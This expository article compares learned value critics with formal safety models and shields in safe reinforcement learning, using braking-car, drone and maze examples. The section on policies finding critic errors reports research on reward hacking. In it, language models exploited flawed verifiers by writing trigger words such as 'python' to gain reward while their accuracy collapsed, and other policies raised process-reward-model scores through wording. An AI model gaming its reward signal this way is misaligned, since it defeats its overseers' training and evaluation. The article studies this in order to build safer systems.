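# Adjudicating disagreements between learned value estimates and formal safety models

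## What does it mean for a critic and a formal safety model to disagree?

Engineers who build robots, self-driving cars and software agents have two main ways of working out whether a situation is safe. They can train a neural network on past experience to predict how situations tend to turn out. Or they can write down what must never happen, add their assumptions about how the world behaves, and compute which situations satisfy the rule. Many systems use both methods, and the results don't always match. The network may rate a situation as safe when the computation classifies it as unsafe. Whoever runs the system then has to find out whether the network overestimates safety, the computation is too restrictive, or the two measure different things.

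A car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 35 metres from a stationary obstacle, on a road with no room to steer around it. The formal model assumes only that the brakes can slow the car by at least 4 m/s². A vehicle braking at a constant rate u from speed v needs v²/(2u) metres to stop, a formula that Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, applies to a robot approaching a wall. At 4 m/s² the car needs 50 metres, so the model forbids the state. The critic, trained on dry roads where braking reaches 8 m/s² and the car can stop in 25 metres, rates the same state as safe. On ice the brakes might manage only 3 m/s², and the car would then need about 67 metres, more than either the model or the critic allows for.

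### What a critic estimates

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A *state* is everything about the system and its surroundings that matters for predicting what happens next. For the car, that is its speed and its distance from the obstacle. An *action* is what the agent can choose at each step, here how hard to brake, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. A *disturbance* is anything outside the agent's control that affects the outcome, such as the grip of the road. In robotics, the term also covers errors in the model itself (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023, *The Safety Filter*).

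The *value* of a state s under a policy π is the average total reward that follows from it:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is an average over everything that might happen, and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. This value can rarely be computed exactly, so a network learns to predict it from experience. The network is called a *critic*, and its prediction is called a *value estimate*. A crash enters the formula as a negative reward weighted by its probability, so enough ordinary reward can outweigh it. A high value estimate therefore becomes a claim about safety only when designers choose a threshold and treat every state with an estimate above it as safe.

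A *safety critic* is closer to the point, because it predicts harm and leaves the task reward out. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train one to estimate

Q^π(s, a) = the probability of a future failure after taking action a in state s and then following π,

with a discount that makes distant failures count for less. Other researchers give the same name to other quantities. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, define it as the smallest safety margin along the path that the current policy would take. For Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, it is the smallest margin under the best control available, whatever the racing policy would have done. A bare "safe" from a safety critic can therefore mean at least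 three different things.

Language models bring in a related network, the *reward model*, which gives a single score r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers train it on pairs of responses, one of which a judge preferred, by minimising

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response pulls ahead. In the standard recipe the score applies to the finished response, and developers discard the network's outputs at every earlier point, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out. A critic, by contrast, predicts from partway through how things will go. When a system passes a step as safe because its reward model scored the step highly, the reward model is doing a critic's job, but what it learned was which responses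 people liked.

### What a formal safety model proves

A *formal safety model* has three parts, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative guarantees, calls a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. The *specification* defines precisely what must never happen, or may happen only with a stated small probability. In the car example, the car must never touch the obstacle. The *environment model* (the paper's "world model") consists of the assumptions: the car moves along a line, the obstacle stays put, and the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s². The third part is the proof or computation, here a line of arithmetic. Each part can be wrong while the others are right. On ice, for example, the arithmetic is still correct, but the brakes no longer deliver 4 m/s². The specification also does not cover the lorry behind, which may not stop as quickly.

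For systems more complex than a braking car, a computer has to search for the forbidden states. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) explains the method with a delivery drone on a grid of streets and buildings, where wind may push the drone off course. The algorithm starts with a list of crash states. It then adds every state in which, whatever the drone does, some gust leads to a state already on the list. For example, in one cell beside a building, flying north and flying east can both end in the wall, so the algorithm adds that cell. It repeats the search until it finds no more states to add.

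The component that enforces the result is a *shield*. It can give the agent a list of permitted actions before each choice, or check the chosen action and replace it if the model doesn't permit it. When no action qualifies, the shield in Pranger and Könighofer's (2026) *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* falls back on the actions with the lowest risk. The car at 35 metres has no permitted action. Under the model, it should have been braking since 50 metres, so the shield can now only brake as hard as possible. In practice, disagreements about a state are therefore often about the earlier action that would lead to it.

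### What both sides are trying to get right

A system that has not yet failed may already be unable to avoid failure. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the basic problem of safety-critical control and extends it to conversations with AI systems, where harmless-looking advice can lead to an accident later. A state should therefore be judged by whether it is *recoverable*, meaning that at least one available policy avoids failure from there against every disturbance considered.

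The order of "at least one" and "every" matters. Suppose a car could swerve left or right, but another driver may close either gap after the car commits. For each thing the other driver might do, some swerve would have worked, but no single swerve works against both, so the state is not recoverable. Derajić reverses the order and requires a control for every disturbance strategy. This is not a weaker condition, because a strategy there is a rule that reacts to the robot's control as the robot applies it, so the disturbance is still chosen last.

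*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that from a state outside the recoverable set, no fixed policy can stay safe for all time with probability one. This doesn't make failure likely, because a policy might still stay safe 999 times in a thousand.

The definition also leaves open which disturbances to consider. Hsu and colleagues tie the answer to the *operational design domain*, the conditions engineers designed the system to handle. The car at 35 metres is recoverable if that domain is dry asphalt, but not if it includes wet leaves that cut braking to 4 m/s². The environment model is an attempt to describe the domain, and it can include disturbances outside the domain or omit ones within it.

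### The four combinations of verdicts

A critic is *overoptimistic* when it rates a state as safer than it is. A formal safety model is *overconservative* when it forbids a state or action that is in fact safe. A formal condition is *sound* when everything it permits is safe under its assumptions, though it may also forbid much that is safe. Hsu and colleagues give the extreme example of a robot that never moves, and so never hits a stationary object. The rule "stay parked" is sound, but it is useless because it is hardly *permissive*, meaning that it allows very few of the safe actions a shield could allow.

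With two possible verdicts on each side, there are four combinations. The distances below are for the car at 20 m/s.

| | Formal model permits | Formal model forbids |
|---|---|---|
| **Critic rates safe** | Agreement (60 m away) | Disputed state (35 m away) |
| **Critic rates unsafe** | Only the critic objects (55 m away, with a critic trained on drivers who brake two seconds late) | Agreement (20 m away) |

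Agreement is no proof of safety. On ice the car at 60 metres is already lost, although both sides pass it.

The *disputed state* is the top right cell, and neither verdict settles it. A sound model's permission proves that a state is safe under the model's assumptions, but its prohibition often means only that the computation failed to find a guarantee. The braking model is simple enough to be exact, so its prohibition does prove that a car that can brake at only 4 m/s² will hit the obstacle. The critic's rating is a prediction from past data. Critics can also err towards caution, some by design. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), for example, trains one to overestimate the probability of failure. Such caution makes these disputes rarer but does not rule them out.

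### Apparent conflict and real conflict

Opposite verdicts don't always contradict each other. Suppose one road in fifty is slippery enough to limit braking to 4 m/s², and the rest are dry. From 35 metres, the car will crash on 2% of roads even with perfect driving. A safety critic with a 5% threshold rates this state as safe, while a formal model that requires safety on every road rates it as unsafe. Both verdicts are correct by their own criteria, so no amount of further driving data would make them agree.

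Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, measured how much the two kinds of claim can differ. They simulated a small car that had to avoid a circular obstacle while a disturbance either reversed its steering at random or pushed it off position. They then trained safety critics on the same learned model of the car's motion. One critic averaged over the likely next states, and another used the worst plausible one. They also used the true equations of motion to compute, on a grid, which states were unsafe in the worst case. The averaging critic rated 13.0% of those states as safe when the steering could reverse, and 33.7% when the disturbance shifted the car's position. The worst-case critic rated 4.6% and 6.6% as safe. Some of these errors come from ordinary learning error, since even the worst-case critic made them. But most of the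 gap between the two critics probably comes from averaging, and many of the averaging critic's "errors" may be good estimates of the average.

A formal model can also use probabilities. Koenighofer and colleagues gave their drone a 5% chance of being blown off course in each cell and computed shields that capped the risk of a crash over the next 20 steps. With the cap at 3% or 5%, the shield let the drone fly between the buildings. With the cap at zero, the drone learned to go around them. The wind and the buildings were the same in every case, so that disagreement is about how much risk to accept. Hsu and colleagues think a small permitted risk suits a robot vacuum cleaner better than a car, because the rare events it allows are often the ones that matter most on the road. They also note that a system may properly pursue its task by average performance while keeping its safety condition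 worst-case, so the mismatch can be a deliberate design choice.

A critic and a formal model can also seem to disagree because most critics estimate something about a particular policy, while a formal model usually covers every policy available. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2023) distinguishes the states from which a particular policy stays safe from the states from which some policy could. The late-braking drivers in the table show the difference. They travel 40 metres before braking and need another 25 to stop on a dry road, so a critic trained on them correctly rates 55 metres as unsafe. The formal model also correctly permits 55 metres, because a prompt driver would stop in 50 metres even when braking at 4 m/s².

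A difference of policy can explain why a critic rates a state as unsafe when the model permits it, but not the reverse. If the current policy actually stays safe from a state, then some policy does, and the state is recoverable. As Yang and colleagues put it, the region where a given policy is safe always lies inside the region where some policy is safe. A difference of policy alone therefore cannot explain a disputed state, where the critic's estimate is more optimistic than the model's. Averaging can explain one, as can a difference in the definition of failure or in the time horizon.

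If the critic and the formal model still disagree when both use the same definition of failure, time span, set of disturbances and tolerance for risk, at least one of them is wrong. In the car example, the answer depends on how much braking is guaranteed. Stopping within 35 metres from 20 m/s takes braking of about 5.7 m/s², so the state is recoverable if and only if the brakes can always deliver that much. Defenders of the formal model can support its prohibition with a *witness*, a concrete course of events that ends in failure: the car brakes fully at 4 m/s² and hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s. The critic's defenders can answer with a *rollout*, a run of the policy from the disputed state, in which the car stops on dry asphalt with 10 metres to spare. Both accounts are accurate, but they describe roads with different grip.

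## Why do learned critics rate unsafe states as safe?

The critic that rates the car as safe at 35 metres gets ice wrong because it learned only from dry roads. But critics also tend to overrate states they have plenty of data on, because of how training uses their estimates, and policies drift towards the states where a critic is most wrong.

### Picking the best of several noisy estimates

Suppose an agent has ten actions to choose from, each with a true value of 0. The critic's estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Many algorithms use the highest of the ten estimates as the value of the state. On average, this overestimates the state's value by about 1.54, even though each estimate is unbiased. The average overestimate would be about 0.56 with two actions and 2.5 with a hundred.

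The highest of several noisy value estimates tends to be too high, an effect called *maximisation bias* or the *optimizer's curse*. Thrun and Schwartz (1993) showed that if errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the bias can reach γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of actions and γ is the discount. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) showed that the errors need not be random or independent. If m equally good actions have estimates that are right on average but have a mean squared error of C, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1, this minimum is 1/3, which occurs when nine estimates are 1/3 too high and the tenth is 3 too low. Any other pattern of errors with the same average and mean squared error gives a larger bias. The bias shrinks when one action is far better than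 the rest, because noise then rarely changes which estimate is highest.

Critics usually learn from their own predictions, and this carries the bias to earlier states. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the training target for an action that leads to a new state s′ is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best action a′ in the new state. Suppose ten actions in an earlier state all lead to the state described above, with no reward on the way and γ = 0.99. Each of them inherits a bias of 0.99 × 1.54, or about 1.52. If their own estimates contain fresh errors of the same size, taking the highest adds another 1.54, and the earlier state looks about 3.06 better than it is.

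Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that overestimation would not harm an agent's choices if it raised every estimate equally, because the ranking of actions would stay the same. But if states are rated safe when their estimates exceed a threshold, adding the same amount to every estimate pushes some unsafe states above it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) tested whether overestimation occurs in practice, using DQN, a neural network that learns to play Atari games from the screen. The paper compared DQN's value estimates with the rewards its policy went on to collect. In the six games plotted, the estimates ended up consistently too high, sometimes vastly so, and in two extreme cases the scores dropped when the overestimation began. The proposed remedy, Double DQN, picks the best action with one network and takes its value from another,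 so an error in the first is less likely to recur in the second. But the second network is only a delayed copy of the first, so the two still share many errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) trained two value functions instead, which reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 games.

### The same bias in predictions of cost

A safety critic predicts harm, so an algorithm that minimizes harm selects the lowest prediction, which tends to be an underestimate. If ten actions are equally harmful and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of the ten predictions is on average 1.54 standard deviations too low.

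Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, looked for this effect in constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent maximises reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. They tested two established algorithms. CPO restricts how far each update can move the policy, and PID Lagrangian adjusts a penalty on cost in response to violations. When the agent exceeds its limit, both shift the policy towards actions with lower predicted cost, which has a similar effect to searching a list of actions for the lowest cost. During training, both algorithms' critics consistently underestimated the true cost, which the researchers calculated by averaging over 1,000 episodes under the current policy.

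The paper's remedy is to store unsafe states in a memory. The algorithm adds more artificial cost the closer the agent comes to these states, and reduces this added cost when the critic starts to overestimate. Gao and colleagues tested the method on four navigation tasks and four tasks in which simulated robots run under a speed limit, with ten million training steps, six random seeds and a cost limit of 25. The bias came close to zero and violations fell markedly, while rewards were similar or better in most comparisons.

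This is good evidence that the bias exists, but weaker evidence about how many violations it causes. The artificial cost uses up part of the agent's allowance, so the method effectively tightens the limit as well as correcting the critic. One comparison suggests that extra caution is not the whole explanation. When the researchers replaced the memory with a fixed extra cost, adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3.

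The bias can also return when a system chooses an action. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* describes an agent that samples a hundred candidate actions and executes the one with the lowest predicted chance of failure. Similar actions probably get similar errors, so the bias should be smaller than with a hundred independent estimates, but picking the lowest of many noisy predictions still tends to favor actions whose risk is underestimated.

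### Failures the critic has rarely or never seen

Suppose a manoeuvre fails once in a thousand attempts. After 500 attempts, there is a 61% chance that the agent has seen no failures, and a critic fitted to that record will put the risk near zero. In the other 39% of cases, the agent has seen at least one failure, so the observed failure rate is 0.2% or more, which is too high. These errors balance on average, but the usual result is an underestimate. An algorithm that selects for low predicted risk will then favour manoeuvres that happen not to have failed yet.

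More experience helps, but it has to include failures. The agent in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* receives only a 1 for failure and a 0 otherwise, so it must fail a few times before its critic can learn anything about danger. Gao and colleagues note that collecting unsafe examples is prohibitively expensive in driving. They also warn that networks can forget. As a policy improves, its recent data contains fewer failures, so the critic gets worse at recognizing the hazard, and a later policy may return to it.

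A critic can also be wrong about states missing from its training data, even when the data contains no noise and the critic fits it well. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed this with ten actions that all had the same true value in each state. For each action, they fitted a curve to the exact values at a handful of states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states each time. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible curve passed through every data point but strayed further from the true values between them, which made the overestimation worse.

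Ordinary trial and error corrects some overestimates: the agent tries an overrated action, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate. This can't happen when the critic learns from a fixed set of recordings, or when a shield keeps the agent out of a forbidden state throughout training. With a shield, the critic never sees an outcome from the forbidden state, so if it rates that state as safe, it is extrapolating from other states.

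### When the policy finds the errors

Training adjusts a policy to raise the critic's score. The policy can do this by behaving better or by moving to states that the critic overrates. Suppose the critic's estimate is a state's true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among states with an estimate of 3, the average true value is only 1.5, and the rest is error. A critic can therefore be accurate on typical states and badly wrong on the ones a policy reaches by maximising its score.

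Research on language models shows which errors a policy can exploit. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program called a verifier marks each answer as right or wrong, and training reinforces the answers it accepts. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of verifier error. The chance of a *random* error depends at most on whether the answer is correct. A *systematic* error depends on some other feature of the question or answer, such as a particular word.

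If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers at random and rejects 10% of correct ones, a correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2, whatever the wrong answer looks like. A policy can then earn more only by being right more often. But suppose the verifier's only fault is that it accepts any answer containing the word "python". If 1% of answers contain the word, the verifier's error rate is at most 1%. A policy that always writes "python" gets full reward even when its answers are wrong, so training reinforces the habit and the error rate rises.

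Egashira and colleagues ran this experiment on sums with several decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct verifier. It stopped at 64.3% when the verifier also accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python". The difference came from the model's behaviour. With "Certainly", it opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic, but with "python" it wrote code-like text and made up the output. When a trigger was frequent, accuracy collapsed if the answers containing it were worse than average, and usually plateaued if they were better.

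The initial error rate poorly predicted how much the verifier would harm training. In one version, the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one. The researchers then removed half of that range, so that it accepted near misses on one side only. This verifier made fewer errors at the start, but training with it went worse, probably because it pushed the model steadily towards over- or underestimates. An error rate measured before training is therefore an unreliable input to later calculations about a disputed state.

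Random errors can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions only lowered one model's score on a maths benchmark from 75.9% to 72.0%, but another model collapsed at 30%. The evidence in their survey is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model and most of the tasks were mathematical.

A critic's errors are mostly systematic. They may start as noise, but once they are in the network's weights, the same state gets the same wrong score every time. Unlike a fixed verifier, a critic can learn from the consequences when the policy visits that state. Egashira and colleagues tested a similar kind of correction by switching to a correct verifier at intervals. Using it on one step in ten mostly rescued the runs that would have levelled off, but preventing collapse required using it on one step in two. Even then, the model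 usually kept the trigger word and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Reward models have the same weakness, because heavy optimisation raises the score by any available means. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of process reward models, which score individual steps of reasoning. When the researchers rephrased the answers of a policy trained against one of these models, 43% of the policy's gain in reward vanished, so that part of the gain had come from wording. In another study, a policy trained on such scores fell from 71% to 31% on a set of school maths problems.

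### Critics that are pessimistic on purpose

One response is to bias the critic the other way. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

α × (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the current policy's actions),

where Q is the predicted probability of failure and α sets the strength of the effect. This raises the predicted risk of what the policy now wants to do and lowers it for actions already on record. In simulated robot tasks, it cut catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. The paper also proves a limit on the probability of failure after each update, but one term contains the factor γ/(1 − γ)², which is 9,900 when γ is 0.99. Unless each update changes the policy very little, the limit promises almost nothing.

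Pessimism can also stop an agent from doing its job. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a conservative critic inflates risk so widely that the policy can't distinguish hazards from unfamiliar but safe places. It instead concentrates pessimism where the critic is uncertain, as measured by how sensitive the critic's parameters are to each training example. The method doubles the weight where predicted cost is above average. For the most uncertain examples, it fills in a cost by averaging the costs of the nearest examples with low uncertainty.

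They tested the critics on two tasks in which a simulated car must press the right button while avoiding hazards, with ten runs per task and a cost budget of 5:

| Critic | Runs completed (easier / harder task) | Average cost (easier / harder task) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% / 0% | 0 / 0 |
| Conservative | 70% / 80% | 7.9 / 14.1 |
| Uncertainty-weighted | 100% / 100% | 15.9 / 13.6 |

The uncertainty-weighted critic finished every run, but on the easier task it incurred twice the conservative critic's cost, and both went well over budget. Costs varied too much between runs for ten runs to settle which critic is safer. The ordinary critic's results fit poorly with the paper's argument, since it has no deliberate pessimism yet completed the fewest runs. Filling in costs from neighbours is also risky, because a narrow hazard surrounded by safe examples would get a low cost.

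Another method trains several critics and uses the highest of their cost estimates. In the example with ten actions, taking the higher of two independent estimates for each action and then choosing the lowest result would shrink the bias from −1.54 to about −0.7. Four independent critics would cancel the bias almost exactly, and more would overestimate the cost. Real critics share training data and so make similar errors, which makes this correction weaker. Gao and colleagues found that using the higher of two critics' estimates reduced the underestimation without eliminating it. Adding critics also won't help the car if none of them was trained on data that includes ice.

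In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) compare the highest predicted cost of an action with the agent's remaining budget. The method leaves the action's weight unchanged if that cost fits within the budget, and multiplies the weight by e^(−x) if the cost exceeds the budget by x. With 5 units left and predictions of 3, 4 and 7, the overshoot is 2 and the action keeps about 14% of its weight. The agent can therefore still choose it, and the researchers don't claim a safety guarantee. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the method cut average cost by 81% compared with the system it was built on, but cut the return by 39%. Kwon and colleagues suggest that poor predictions of the robot's motion made the critics too cautious there. On a four-legged robot, cost fell by 74% while the return rose by 31%, so pessimism doesn't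 always reduce the return.

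## Why do formal models forbid states that are safe?

A formal model is sound if every state it permits is safe, even if it also forbids some safe states. When engineers can't describe a system exactly, they simplify it in ways that shrink the set of permitted states, because that preserves the proof. Each simplification may forbid a few more safe states, and these add up.

A formal model can forbid a safe state because of an error in the environment model, in an abstraction that groups states together, or in the specification. The remedy depends on the source of the error. For example, better road measurements can justify a less pessimistic braking assumption, but they can't fix a badly chosen rule in the specification.

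### Pessimistic assumptions about the world

The simplest cause is a worst-case bound on a physical quantity. For example, the braking figure of 4 m/s² makes the model forbid every distance below 50 metres. If the engineers also allow for brakes that respond half a second late, this adds 10 metres at 20 m/s, so the model forbids every distance below 60 metres. If weak grip and slow brakes each occur independently on one trip in fifty, they coincide on one trip in 2,500, but the model applies the 60-metre limit on every trip.

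Uncertainty about probabilities has a similar effect. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) study systems that perceive their surroundings through an unreliable neural network. (A POMDP is a model in which the system can't observe the true state directly.) They estimate the network's error rates from labelled data and give the shield a range for each rate instead of a single number.

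One of the paper's examples has two possible situations and an action that is safe only in the first. The system initially gives the first situation a probability of 40–60%. It then receives a reading that occurs 70–90% of the time in the first situation and 20–40% of the time in the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first situation is now between 54% and 87%. A shield that requires at least 60% uses the lower bound, 54%, and blocks the action. Using the midpoints of the three input ranges would give 73%, and the shield would permit the action.

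Scarbro and Mangal's shield also allows the error rates to take a new worst value at every step, even if the real rates are fixed. They chose this partly because it makes the computation manageable.

In the simulated tests, a run counted as "stuck" if the shield blocked every action. In an aircraft taxiing task, a shield using single estimates failed in 35.5% of runs and got stuck in 15.5%. A shield using ranges failed in 25.5% and got stuck in 21.5%, so the share of runs that finished safely rose from 49% to 53%. In a grid with obstacles, using ranges instead of single estimates cut failures from 16% to 6% but raised stuck runs from 52% to 80%, so the share that finished safely fell from 32% to 14%. These figures come from 200 runs per condition, with each shield at the setting that gave it the fewest failures. An older type of shield, which tracks only which states are possible and not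 how likely they are, got stuck at the first step in almost every taxiing run.

A model can also forbid a safe state because it leaves out something the system could do later. Suppose the lane beside the obstacle is empty. Moving 3 metres sideways and straightening takes about 1.7 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², and the car covers just under 35 metres in that time. It could therefore avoid the obstacle from 35 metres even with poor grip, but a model that includes only braking still forbids that state. Some proofs about aircraft similarly leave out later actions by assuming that a pilot follows one advisory forever.

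### How data make a shield less strict

When the uncertainty comes from too little data, more data can reduce it. Suppose an action never actually fails, and the shield permits actions with a failure probability of up to 5%. After 10 trials without a failure, a standard 95% confidence interval still includes failure probabilities of up to 31%, so the shield blocks the action. The shield first permits it after 72 trials. The upper limit falls to 3.6% after 100 trials and 0.37% after 1,000. If the designers want 95% confidence in a thousand such intervals at once, each interval has to be wider, and the shield doesn't permit the action until 207 trials.

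Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields from intervals of this kind. They treat the problem as a game in which the agent chooses actions and an imaginary adversary chooses the worst transition probabilities that the intervals allow. The shield permits only behaviour that keeps the probability of a violation below the limit whatever the adversary chooses. Narrower intervals give the adversary fewer options, so the shield permits more behaviour.

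The researchers tested this on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and a Pacman game, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With very few samples, they sometimes couldn't build a shield because no behaviour met the limit in the worst case. With more samples, the shields worked but rewards were low. With the most data, rewards came close to those of a shield built from the true probabilities. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever the researchers could build them. Shields based on single best estimates often gave higher rewards but frequently broke the limit at small and moderate sample sizes. The safety check was coarse, with 15 episodes per evaluation and three random seeds.

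More data can't remove real variation between roads, though. The shield would need information about which kind of road it is on to permit more on dry roads.

### Safe and unsafe states in the same cell

Formal methods often work on an *abstraction*, a simplified description that treats many states as one. If a group contains both safe and unsafe states, a sound shield has to forbid the whole group, including the safe states. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) quantifies this loss.

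The robots in this study plan with a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next. The network's encoder compresses each camera image and sensor reading into a list of numbers called a *latent*. A *safety filter*, a learned shield, reads the latent and a proposed action, then either accepts the action or brakes. If the encoder gives two states identical latents, no filter that reads only the latent can distinguish them.

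In recorded data, two latents are almost never identical, so the researchers group similar latents and actions into *cells*. Each recorded *transition*, meaning one action taken in one state, falls into a cell and has a label of safe or unsafe. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If cell j holds aⱼ safe and bⱼ unsafe transitions,

overlap = (sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells).

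The theorem covers filters that make one decision per cell. If such a filter accepts no unsafe transition in the data, it must refuse at least the overlap, which is the share of safe transitions in cells that also contain an unsafe one. This is because the filter has to refuse each of those cells, including the safe transitions in it. The bound is exact, because a filter that refuses only those cells refuses exactly this share.

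Here is a small example with 100 safe and 20 unsafe transitions:

| Cell | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 5 |
| D | 10 | 14 |

The filter has to refuse B, C and D, so the overlap is (30 + 20 + 10)/100 = 60%. Half of this overlap comes from the single unsafe transition in B. A filter that could accept one unsafe transition in twenty would keep B and refuse only 30% of the safe transitions. A better encoder might instead split B into a cell with 29 safe transitions and a cell with one safe and one unsafe transition, which would cut the overlap to 31% without accepting any unsafe transitions.

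Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three existing designs. The first trains a filter on the latent of an ordinary world model. The second adds safety labels to the world model's own training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the safety labels. In their simulation, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze containing one randomly placed block, which is visible only in the camera image. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

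For the deployed filters, the researchers used trained classifiers instead of cells. They set each threshold by conformal calibration, which uses held-out examples to limit errors, so that every filter accepted about 2% of hazards.

| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 32% |
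| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 72% |

With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as with no filter, and the share of runs ending in a collision fell from 48% to 7%. The other two filters prevented slightly more collisions but stopped the planner before it reached most goals.

To find out why, the researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model never distinguished the two scenes, so it was right about both in 0% of pairs. Adding safety labels to the world model's training raised this to only 10%. The filter on the separate encoder was right about both scenes in 86% of pairs.

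The overlap depends on how finely the researchers divide the latents into cells. With 200 cells instead of 100, it fell to about 85% for the ordinary world model and 37% for the separate encoder. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero. The theorem also doesn't limit a classifier that can make different decisions within a cell, which is why the third filter refused only 16% of safe actions despite an overlap of about 45%.

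Lost information does not explain all the refusals. A classifier given the true positions of the ball and the block still refused 26% of safe actions, more than the classifier that used the separate encoder, so part of the problem must be how well each classifier learned. The study used only one maze and one world model, so the ranking of the designs may not carry over to other systems.

Scarbro and Mangal's results also suggest that runs get stuck more often when observations are coarse. Their obstacle grid, which produced the 80% stuck rate, has 50 states but only three possible observations. In a pole-balancing task with 82 states and 82 observations, every shield they could run completed about 97–99% of runs safely, and no runs got stuck. The tasks differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison.

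### Rules that are stricter than the harm

A specification can forbid harmless states even when the model of the world is perfect, because designers often replace the harm they care about with something easier to state or measure. "Never come within two metres of an obstacle" is a reasonable substitute for "never crash", but a car parking slowly breaks the first rule without endangering anyone. In the maze experiment, even a gentle touch of a wall counts as a hazard.

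A demand for zero risk can be too strict in the same way. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classical shield blocks any action with even a tiny probability of leading to failure. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to the next state with given probabilities.) In one test, set in a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, an agent that ignored safety fell into the pit 12.5% of the time. The classical shield permitted only 2% of this agent's actions. A shield that allowed a 10% chance of falling permitted 20% of them, and one that allowed a 20% chance permitted 97%.

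### Why no shield can permit everything safe

Allowing some risk in the specification introduces another kind of overconservatism, which better modelling can't remove. Heck and colleagues proved that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy unrestricted. A classical shield does both when the limit is zero.

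Suppose a delivery drone's chance of crashing must not exceed 5%. The wind carries it to place A or place B with equal probability. At each place it can take a safe route or a shortcut with a 10% chance of a crash. A policy that takes the shortcut only at A, or only at B, crashes 5% of the time, which is within the limit. A policy that takes it at both crashes 10% of the time.

Now the drone is at A, and the policy chooses the shortcut. The risk limit covers A and B together, so the shield has to divide the allowed risk between them without information about what the policy would have done at B. If it blocks the shortcut at A, it interferes with the safe policy that takes the shortcut only there. If it permits that shortcut, it has to block the one at B to stay within the limit, which interferes with the safe policy that takes the shortcut only at B.

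Heck and colleagues offer several compromises:

- An *optimistic* shield assumes that the policy would have been as safe as possible everywhere else. It permits both shortcuts, so it never blocks a safe policy, but the drone may crash 10% of the time.
- A *pessimistic* shield assumes that the policy would have been as dangerous as possible everywhere else. It blocks both shortcuts and guarantees the limit. In the experiments, it permitted the same actions as the classical shield.
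- A *saturated* shield guarantees the limit and permits so much that allowing any further policy would break it. It might permit the shortcut at A and block it at B, or the reverse.

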